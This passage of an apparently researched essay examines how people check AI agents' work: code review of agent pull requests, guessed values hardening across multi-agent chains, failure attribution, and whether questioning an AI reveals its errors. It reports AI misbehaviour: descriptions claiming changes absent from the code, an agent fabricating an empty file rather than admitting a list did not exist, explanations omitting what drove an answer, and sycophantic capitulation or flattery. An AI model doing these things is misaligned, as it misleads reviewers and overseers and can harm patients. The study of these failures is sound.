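It isn't clear that reviews of agents' work are becoming more careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More changes may be getting a review while each review becomes more cursory. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, cite research in which most agent-written pull requests got no review. The findings may differ because the studies covered different periods or projects. GitHub's records also miss reviews that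 happen elsewhere, and some of the "human-written" changes probably contain AI-written code.

Projects merge agent-written changes faster than human-written ones, although the relative gap has narrowed. In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, the median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. For human-written changes, it rose from about five hours to eight. 50.2% of the agent-written changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of the human-written ones.

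Yet when a conversation does start, it seems to last longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more defects or needed more attempts to get the change they wanted, but the number of rounds doesn't show how many defects they missed.

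Some projects also use AI reviewers, but these don't seem to do everything that human reviewers do. Estes and colleagues report that more than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments in the same conversations were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also tried to understand the change and passed on knowledge.

In many agent-written pull requests, the closest thing to an author's explanation is a description the agent wrote, which can be false. Estes and colleagues describe a study by Gong and others of 23,247 agent-written pull requests. The most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", work that the description claims but the diff doesn't contain. Reviewers can catch these by comparing the description with the diff, and projects were far less likely to merge pull requests with serious mismatches. It is harder to notice when the description and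 the code match each other but not what the developer wanted.

### Does the AI label change the decision?

Since reviewers say they trust AI-written code less, they might decide differently if they learn that an AI wrote it. Singh and colleagues tested this in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) by asking 385 developers to decide whether to accept a code revision, a small change proposed in response to a reviewer's comment. They varied how complex the code was and whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

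The label had no statistically supported effect on developers' decisions, according to the summary by Rahman and colleagues. But developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A team that wants to catch more errors may therefore benefit more from keeping changes simple than from labeling them.

This is good evidence that an AI label alone doesn't make reviewers careful. It doesn't refute the survey, because respondents were thinking of whole pull requests, which may be large and come from someone who can't explain them. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't prove there is none.

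Rahman and colleagues also describe two smaller studies with students that did find differences. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written. Tang and colleagues studied 28 students and found that those who knew an AI had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better in some respects.

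Being told that an AI wrote a change is also different from having no author to question. Singh and colleagues changed the name on the revision, but not whether the developer could question anyone about it. A reviewer may have no questions about a simple AI-written fix with good tests, and the human named on another change may be unable to explain it.

### When nobody responds to the reviewer

A reviewer who comments on an agent's change may get no response. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, looked for abandoned changes among 33,707 agent-written pull requests. They counted a pull request as abandoned if a human had given feedback, no new code had followed for more than 14 days, and the project had rejected it.

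The paper gives two abandonment rates, 3.8% and 10%. The 3.8% is the overall rate from a check of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, which would mean about 90 were abandoned. The 10% appears without explanation in a summary of the findings, but it matches the rate for one agent, Codex, and probably refers to that. The other three agents' rates range from 0.9% for Devin to 3.1% for Claude, so 3.8% is the better figure to quote for agents in general.

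Neither rate measures how often reviewers' questions go unanswered. The definition leaves out pull requests that nobody formally rejected, which may stay open for months. Only new code counts as a response, so an agent that answered a question in words and changed nothing would still count as having abandoned the work. The definition may also include changes that a maintainer closed with an explanation that needed no response.

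Dao and colleagues conclude that agents do well on narrow tasks but struggle with the back-and-forth that human contributors handle easily. People also abandon changes, but they didn't measure how often. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), Rahman, Akter and colleagues studied 14,234 stalled pull requests in 19 projects, about 1% of all pull requests there, and linked the stalling mainly to missing replies, late feedback and unclear next steps. Their definition differs from the one Dao and colleagues used, so comparing the two rates can't show whether agents or people are more likely to leave a reviewer without an answer. The agents Dao and colleagues studied also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

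Agents were less likely to abandon a pull request if its description stated a plan. A plan lets the reviewer see what the agent intended, which may make the feedback easier to act on. But easy tasks may also be easier to plan, and the researchers detected plans by searching for keywords such as "plan:" and "steps:".

Abandonment is probably a smaller problem than changes that nobody questions. In the same collection, 28.3% of the pull requests merged within a minute, nearly all of them from Codex. Nobody can review much code on GitHub in a minute, although some developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request.

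### What researchers have not tested

None of these studies shows how having no author to ask affects the number of defects reviewers miss. The survey records what people say they do, and the repository studies count reviews, comments and merges. Comparing missed defects in real agent-written and human-written changes wouldn't isolate that effect either, because the changes also differ in size, style, quality and who reviews them.

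Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same changes with planted errors, some of them intent errors, and letting only half of the reviewers question the person who made the decisions. If Agarwal and colleagues are right about lost intent, the reviewers who couldn't ask would take longer and miss more errors, especially intent errors. They might also block more correct changes.

Estes and colleagues plan a trial that would measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. It will compare reviewers who see only the diff with reviewers who see the agent's trajectory or evidence extracted from it. The trial won't vary whether reviewers can question an author.

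## What changes when the output comes from a chain of agents?

Many AI products split a task among several agents, each working from what the previous one passed on. This makes the final output harder to check, because one agent's guess can look like a recorded fact by the time it reaches the person checking it.

### A guessed dose, step by step

Suppose a clinic uses four agents to turn hospital discharge letters into medication orders. A patient has come home taking 50 mg of hydralazine four times a day for high blood pressure, but the hospital doctor forgot to include the strength and wrote "continue hydralazine four times a day" in the letter.

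1. The first agent reads the letter and summarizes it accurately, with no strength for the hydralazine.
2. The second agent turns the summary into a drug list with a box for each dose. It finds no dose for hydralazine, so it enters a usual one, 25 mg.
3. The third agent checks the list for interactions between the drugs and finds none.
4. The fourth agent drafts an order for hydralazine 25 mg, four times a day.

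The clinic's operator, who has to check the order, sees a normal dose and no flagged drug interactions, and nothing appears to be missing. If the operator accepts the order, the patient gets half the treatment her doctor intended.

Until the second agent filled the box, anyone could see that the strength was missing. Its guess turned a visible error into an intent error. The third and fourth agents worked from the list, so they couldn't tell the guessed dose from the copied ones.

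Asking what strength of hydralazine the patient was taking when she left the hospital would have recovered the dose. The second agent was in the best position to raise the question, but no agent in the chain could have answered it, because the letter doesn't give the strength. The question had to go to the hospital doctor or to the patient, who could check the bottle. The operator could also have asked, but only after opening the letter and noticing that the strength was missing, and nothing in the order indicated a need to check.

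A human clerk might also have filled in the usual dose. But the operator could have asked the clerk where the 25 mg came from, and the clerk would probably have remembered guessing.

### How assumptions harden at handoffs

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, audited 824 logs of agents working together and classified the errors in the messages between them. In 29.1% of the errors, a message left out something the next agent needed, such as a unit or a condition, so that later steps "harden a wrong default". In 36.8%, an agent passed on a wrong value that others reused without checking. Another 27.3% were mix-ups about what a name or pronoun referred to, and the remaining 6.8% were tasks given to an unsuitable agent. The hydralazine order contains both of the most common errors, a missing strength at the first handoff and a wrong value, 25 mg, at the second.

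Agents often guess when they could ask. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and described 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite a study in which about one in three failures were breakdowns between agents, including failures to ask for clarification.

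Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a single sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent finds the departure airport and cabin class empty, and sends the chatbot back to ask the contractor.

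A form alone wouldn't have helped the hydralazine patient, because the second agent was filling in a form when it guessed. The form also has to accept "not stated" as an entry, and the agent needs an instruction to use it. Software that rejects a list with an empty dose almost forces the agent to guess.

Once a guess is in a shared record, even people who know it is wrong may struggle to remove it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them it wasn't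 real. Those models are old now, and newer ones may be easier to correct. But the empty file, like the 25 mg in the drug list, gave later agents something that looked like evidence.

### Who answers for the guess

At least three parties had some control over the hydralazine order. The operator accepted it. The clinic, as the deployer, connected the four agents and decided that each would see only the previous one's output. The developer built an extraction agent that fills gaps with usual values. Each can reasonably blame the others, because the operator saw no gap, the clinic bought agents that had presumably passed their tests, and the developer may not have known that anyone would turn the agent's drug lists into orders. If the agents come from different companies, the dispute involves several developers.

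Testing each agent separately might not have revealed the problem. In a test of the extraction agent alone, it might even score higher by entering the usual dose, which is right more often than a blank. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so someone has to check the whole system too, and the results must reach a person who can act on them.

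Reid and colleagues separate the question of which agent caused an outcome from that of who authorized the agent. They think a single organization can answer the second question by giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a named owner, and deciding in advance who is accountable for what. The patient would then know whom to complain to, but the owner of the extraction agent may know no more than the operator about where the 25 mg came from.

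### Finding the step that caused the error

If the clinic learns that the dose was wrong, it will want to know which agent made the mistake and when. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models correctly identified the decisive step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

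Newer tools do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has a model judge whether the receiving agent in each handoff it examines used its information faithfully, for instance by not treating an uncertain claim as established. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on failures with complete records, including everything each agent had received. The table gives the best results from *DeFA*, the results from *BLADE* for three of its five sets of failures, and the main result from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

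| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, natural failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Natural failures of automatically assembled teams of agents | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Natural failures of a hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Planted errors in the same kind of system | 84.0% | 80.9% |
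| Chen and colleagues | Natural failures, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), which replays a successful run up to a certain step and then injects a mistake, so each failure has one known cause. The results for natural failures are a better guide to what a clinic could expect, because real failures are messier. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that natural failures often come from several errors that compound. The people who label these failures also can't rerun the task from a corrected step to see whether it would have succeeded.

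Even experts disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might think it was fine to start by writing code. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are. That seems right, and a list of plausible faulty steps can help a developer repair the chain, but it is less useful for deciding who should answer for the error.

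The choice of rule can also change which agent is blamed. Under the rule in Who&When, the second agent caused the wrong hydralazine dose. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch such errors, because the run could still be saved until then. Under their rule, the third agent would be at fault if the clinic had told it to check doses against the letter.

In a small sample, natural failures seem to be hard to trace however many agents took part, so the number of agents may not explain the low scores. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test on planted errors because tools already trace nearly all of them. But the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected include 44 from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent, and the same method found the right step in 29.6% of those, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems.

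Good records make errors much easier to trace. When Chen and colleagues hid what each agent had received and how the system was set up, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 17%. With complete records, a person could find the hydralazine error quickly, because the records would show a dose in the second agent's output but none in its input.

All of these tools start from a run already known to have failed. An operator reviewing a draft order doesn't yet know whether the run has failed. So the tools can help a clinic fix its chain afterwards, but the accuracy figures don't show how many wrong orders they would catch.

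### Can an AI checker replace the question?

The clinic could add a fifth agent to check the other four. How much that helps depends on where the missing information is. Guo and colleagues describe a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. An AI checker could catch this by comparing the answer with the program's result, without asking anyone.

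An AI checker that reads the letter can discover that the 25 mg in the hydralazine order has no source. This is useful because it makes the gap visible again, but the checker still can't supply the right dose, so someone has to ask. A checker that receives only the drug list can't find the gap.

Later agents often let earlier errors through. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain that produced a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case it describes, agents criticized each other's answers and suppressed a correct minority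 view.

AI checkers also raise false alarms. With planted errors, 59.5% of the decisions that Guo and colleagues' handoff audit flagged were the decisive mistake. With natural failures, the figure was 11.9%, more than twice the 5.2% for decisions without a flag. About seven out of eight flags in natural failures therefore pointed to a step other than the decisive one, though some of those steps may have contained smaller mistakes. An operator who followed up every flag would ask many questions that didn't lead to the cause.

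Extra checkers help less when they make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. An AI checker from another company might therefore also accept 25 mg as the obvious dose. The invented list spread among the agents in the AI Village even though they came from different companies.

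Shared errors aren't common in every task, though. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had a Claude model and a GPT model classify the same documents independently. The models agreed on 88% of 819 classifications, though Treude and Baltes warn that both could have made the same errors. Treude then audited a random 15% of the 550 classifications where both models also agreed with his own earlier, AI-assisted classification, and changed only one. The documents contained everything needed to check those classifications, which isn't true of the hydralazine dose.

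### Agents that ask

Lin and colleagues built a module that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and how to word it. They first trained it on examples from a stronger model. They then rewarded it when a question resolved the issue and when the whole task succeeded, and penalized it for asking too often. The module raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to the time and cost.

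This is a modest gain, but it suggests that some errors at handoffs are easy to prevent. The module is limited because it asks other agents, not people. If it notices that the strength is missing and asks the first agent, that agent might reread the letter and report that no strength is given. But it could also reply "25 mg", which would seem to answer the question. In training, that exchange would be penalized if the final answer was wrong, but in a clinic nobody may find out about the error.

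*MAC* (2025) describes a system that decides when to ask the user for clarification, and whether the supervising agent or a specialist agent should ask. Its example is a restaurant booking, where the user knows what they want. The clinic's operator doesn't know the patient's dose, so a useful question from the second agent would have to include the incomplete line from the letter and the name of the hospital doctor the operator could call.

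## Can the checker ask the AI instead?

A checker who has no responsible author to call has good reasons to ask an AI instead. An AI answers at any hour, and it will patiently explain an order or a code change for as long as the checker keeps asking.

Developers can train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that writes a "confession" after its main answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and judging whether it followed them. In training, OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it 4.4% of the time.

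That is a low rate, but nearly all the misses happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. Many intent errors are of this kind. If a doctor asks for hydralazine but means hydroxyzine, an AI that writes the order for hydralazine has followed its instructions, so it has no violation to report.

### Does questioning an AI help people find its errors?

A good test would give people outputs with planted errors and let only half of those people question the AI. The studies closest to this are not very encouraging.

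In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict bike rentals using a forecasting model that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Some participants could question a chatbot about the model, while others had written guidance. Both groups predicted better than the model did, but the chatbot gave no measurable advantage. Participants located the model's weak spots about a third of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The study was a small pilot and participants made little use of the help, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The chatbot was explaining another model's forecasts rather than a decision of its own.

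Asking questions can also make people too trusting. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He and Aishwarya (2025) found that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more when they could discuss it with an assistant instead of reading a dashboard. Both groups relied on the system too much, and assistants built on large language models made this worse.

*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Walsh, describes a situation closer to a checker's. Seventy-two consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a company's clothing brands to invest in, and many challenged its suggestions. GPT-4 responded with more statistics and then with apologies and flattery, but it kept its original conclusion. Newer models may behave differently.

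People may also be less critical of an AI's answers when the AI asks the questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study with 180 participants, people agreed with 57% of an AI's erroneous responses and pointed out the error in 38% of cases when it answered straight away. When it asked clarifying questions first, they agreed with 66% and pointed out the error in 30%. Perhaps they assumed that an AI that asked sensible questions had understood the answers.

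Having a second AI argue against the first may help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. When a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. When two AIs argued for opposite statements, it rose from 41% to 58%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and participants may have read these exchanges without asking any questions. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that judges, including human ones, did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser.

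Even a debate couldn't recover the hydralazine dose that the hospital doctor left out of the discharge letter.

### What the AI can still read

Suppose four agents worked on the clinic's order for hydralazine 25 mg, and the second one guessed the dose. If a pharmacist asks about the order, the answer she gets depends on which session receives her question and what that session can read.

If she reaches the original session, the AI can read the conversation and the files it opened, but it may not have its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes an older arrangement in which the model answered follow-up questions after the system had removed its reasoning from earlier turns. Newer Claude models can use their earlier reasoning if the software sends it back unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the system drops that reasoning if the conversation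 moves to a model that can't read it or, for some models, to an unconnected account. Claude then "answers without that reasoning", and the request produces no error message. The software receives a list of what the system dropped, but a pharmacist typing into a chat window probably wouldn't see it.

Even the original session may be the wrong one to ask, because the fourth agent only copied the 25 mg dose from the drug list. A new session with the complete log could trace the dose back to the second agent's guess. Without the log, a new session can confirm that 25 mg is a usual dose of hydralazine, which the checker could also look up in a reference book.

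The original session seems to offer little advantage for finding ordinary mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had an AI look for them. The score combined how many errors the AI found with how many of its reports were right. A fresh session without the history scored 28.6%, one review in the original session 27.1%, and a helper agent that knew the context 23.8%, but these differences could be due to chance. The fresh session clearly beat only a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. All the scores are low, and Song did not test whether the AI could explain a choice.

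A model might also have information about its own decision that isn't in the log. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without watching how you behave. Models can seem to have such access when they don't. The paper describes a model that seemed able to report its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. When users asked it for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. It was inferring the temperature from the style of its sentence, as any reader could have done.

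Researchers disagree about whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained themselves better than other models could, even more capable ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that this isn't evidence of introspection, because it follows from how the models are built: a model already works with its own internal representations. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about how one of them behaved, and the other predicted that behavior just as well. For a pharmacist, keeping the full log probably matters more than being able to ask the same model.

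### Whether the answer gives the real reason

A *faithful explanation* states the factors that actually produced the output. Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers usually don't know those factors, but they can add one themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

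Anthropic tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more honest.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and found that they mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. They mentioned it least often (35.5%) when the hint was an answer they had supposedly given earlier. An AI renewing a prescription might likewise keep a dose mainly because it was there before, then cite a guideline to justify it.

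Checkers who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. They may also leave most of their reasoning out of a short answer. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

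METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks these experiments set a very high bar. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model with difficult tasks, which can be useful to read even if it leaves out some influences. This seems right for a long calculation, where the model needs the scratchpad. It is less reassuring for a dose that the model could fill in without any working. (Reasoning that a system displays without being asked raises separate design questions.)

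There is also more favorable evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do next. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second AI then predicted the model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the second AI's errors that the explanation removed:

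(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for instance, the explanation would have removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

So asking for a reason can be worthwhile, but 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting AIs got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

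A checker can often learn more by changing the input than by asking the AI for a reason. Karvonen and colleagues describe a programming function, randomNum, with two inputs named max and min. Google's Gemma model usually gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, the number of responses with this error fell from 26 out of 30 to 1, so the original names had evidently caused it.

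The clinic could do something similar by running its four agents on a copy of the letter that gives the strength as 50 mg. If the order changed to 50 mg, the clinic would know that the agents use a stated strength and have reason to suspect that the original 25 mg was only a default. A human author can't repeat a decision this cleanly, because they remember making it. The clinic still wouldn't know from this test what the patient was actually taking.

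### What happens when the checker objects

An AI's answer is most useful to a checker if the AI gives up wrong answers when challenged and keeps correct ones. Many models don't do this. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in about 42% and 43% of challenges, and withdrew the correct answer without giving a new one in a further 1.4% and 8.2%. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information undid correct answers but didn't fix wrong ones. Asking the question again didn't fix wrong answers either.

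A confident tone may sway an AI more than a good argument does. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave in to a casual, confident objection 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a fully reasoned rebuttal.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran a more careful test on 11 recent models. They replayed each conversation with and without the objection, because a model may change its answer even when nobody objects. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection, and most of these recalculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku changed correct answers more often than wrong ones.

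Even Sonnet 4.6 was harder to correct when its answer came with a full derivation. The researchers planted derivations in the conversation, some correct and some with an error in one step. The model corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of replies under one wording of the objection and 38% under another, and abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%. This is much better than giving in to every objection, but the model still left about half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

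The wording of an objection matters too. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how easily a model gave in to a contrary opinion and how easily it gave in when a user merely disputed its answer. GPT-5 mini was the model most affected by opinions but hardly moved when the user mildly disputed it. A hospital that had tested its AI only with "are you sure?" wouldn't know how it reacts to "I think it should be 50 mg".

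### "Did you mean this dose?"

Suppose the pharmacist asks the AI that wrote the clinic's order whether it meant 25 mg of hydralazine. The AI replies that it did, and that this is a usual dose. Both statements are true, because the fourth agent deliberately copied 25 mg from the drug list. But the AI would have given the same answer if the hospital doctor had chosen 25 mg, so the pharmacist still can't tell whether the dose is right for this patient.

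She then says that 25 mg looks low. The AI apologizes and changes the order to 50 mg, which happens to be correct. But she can't know that, because the AI might have made the same change if 25 mg had been correct.

An invented example shows how little pharmacists learn by asking the AI about its own orders. Suppose they question 100 orders, of which 20 are wrong. That is about the share of queries about laboratory results that led to a change at Chiba University Hospital. The AI confirms all 80 correct orders and 18 of the wrong ones, so 18% of the confirmed orders are wrong, compared with 20% before anyone asked. If the pharmacists then object to all 100 orders, and the AI retracts 40 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, 23% of the retracted orders are wrong, which is still close to the original 20%.

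Training a model to admit mistakes doesn't completely solve this. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, in tests for made-up facts, OpenAI's confession model correctly admitted making something up in 39.2% of cases and falsely admitted it in 11%. More than a fifth of its admissions were therefore false.

The pharmacist would do better to ask where the 25 mg came from, because she can check the answer without trusting the AI's account of itself. If the AI can read the log and replies that the letter gives no strength, she can open the letter to confirm this, then call the hospital. If it replies that the letter says 25 mg, she can check that too.

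### People misreport their reasons too

It would be unfair to hold an AI to a standard that people don't meet. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the one on the far right. When asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. The shoppers were much like a model that follows a hint and then gives a different reason for its answer.

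People also forget, and a doctor who remembers nothing about an old order can rely only on the chart. An AI with the log might do better than the doctor, because it can read the whole record in seconds.

However, the shoppers knew which pair of stockings they had chosen but were wrong about why. A doctor who says "I meant hydroxyzine" is likewise reporting what they chose, which is enough to answer most queries. The pharmacist could correct the order even if the doctor was wrong about why they preferred hydroxyzine to another antihistamine.

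A human author may also know things that nobody wrote down. The hospital doctor may remember that the patient felt dizzy on a higher dose, or that the plan was to lower the dose after two weeks. An AI can't recall a conversation it never received, although it could take part in more conversations. Doctronic's AI, for example, interviews patients itself, so its log may contain facts that the patient's own doctor doesn't know.

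The other difference is that a doctor who confirms a wrong dose may have to answer for it to the patient, an employer or a court. This gives the doctor a reason to check the chart before confirming the dose. But a doctor who fears blame may also defend a mistake that an AI would readily admit. An AI faces no such consequences for a careless answer, though the company that runs it might. OpenAI's method rewards honest admissions, but only during training, before the model answers the pharmacist.

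A checker gets neither advantage from a human who simply passes on the AI's reply.

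## Can a named human restore the missing responsibility?

Many software projects and research venues now require a human to take responsibility for anything an AI helped to produce. Such a rule can ensure that there is someone to blame, someone who understands the output, or someone who can change the decision. A responsible author fills all three roles, but a nominal author may only be someone to blame.

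Suppose a reviewer asks why an agent's code deletes idle accounts after 30 days. A contributor who is accountable for the code but doesn't understand it can reply "I take full responsibility for it", but the reviewer still won't know whether 30 days is right. One who understands the change can explain that the agent chose 30 days and that the company's rule is 90. Someone with the authority to change the number then has to correct it.

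### What open-source projects require

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 51% require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% require a "human in the loop", a phrase that can mean anything from pressing the submit button to understanding every line.

Projects used to get much of this without a rule. Robles and German (2026) point out in *You can contribute if you...* that contributing once took enough work to show some commitment. According to rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), the volunteers who review its scientific software could always assume that the code reflected decisions by its human authors, but now a reviewer may think harder about the design than the person who submitted it.

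The *AI Contribution Guidelines* from Coder, a company that makes tools for programmers, mainly ensure that there is someone to blame. When an AI wrote most of a pull request, the submitter is personally accountable for the content and must use an account linked to a human, test the change and supply screenshots. But the submitter doesn't have to explain the code. If the developer wanted accounts to disappear after 90 days but the code removed them after 30, a screenshot of an account disappearing after 30 days would still count as evidence of testing.

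Asterisk, which makes telephone software, asks more of contributors. Its *AI Policy* lets them submit only changes they can debug and own, and the project refuses any fix they can't explain. If they don't fully understand some part, they must add a comment describing how they checked it. The comment shows the reviewer where to look and makes them less likely to mistake a guess for a decision.

The LLVM compiler project requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to. Its *AI Tool Use Policy* treats the contributor as the author, requires them to be able to answer questions during review, and bans agents that act without human approval. *It's FOSS* reports that this wording replaced vaguer clauses about "owning the contribution".

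Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, went through a similar revision. In May 2026 a developer proposed an AI policy whose first draft made contributors "responsible for any code they publish". Another developer, kanzure, asked what "responsible" meant, and the proposer deleted the sentence (willcl-ark, 2026, *doc: add an AI contribution policy*). Under the revised draft, people were not to submit AI-written code unless they knew the programming language, could have written the code themselves, and understood the surrounding code and the effect of the change. They also had to explain the change in their own words.

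Both revisions seem like improvements. A reviewer can ask a contributor about the code and judge the answer, but can't test whether the contributor feels responsible. A contributor who has reviewed the code can decide whether 30 days is right, even if they never learn why the agent chose it. Making that decision turns the contributor from a nominal author into a responsible one.

A maintainer closed an earlier Bitcoin Core proposal, *add LLM section to CONTRIBUTING.md* (2026), on May 12 because it was controversial and had drawn many objections. The second proposal was still open on June 22. The project seems to have adopted it by August 21, when jonatack (2026), in *Add AI policy*, described a new draft as based on "Bitcoin Core's AI Policy".

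### Replies written by an AI

A contributor who has accepted responsibility may still hand the reviewer's question to an AI. In January 2026 R. Tyler Croy, a maintainer of the data software delta-rs, wrote on a mailing list that some contributors didn't understand their AI-generated code and, when reviewers asked for clarification, had the AI "generate more incorrect commentary". A maintainer named Andrew replied that the same thing had happened at his project, DataFusion, and that reviewers would do better to use the AI directly.

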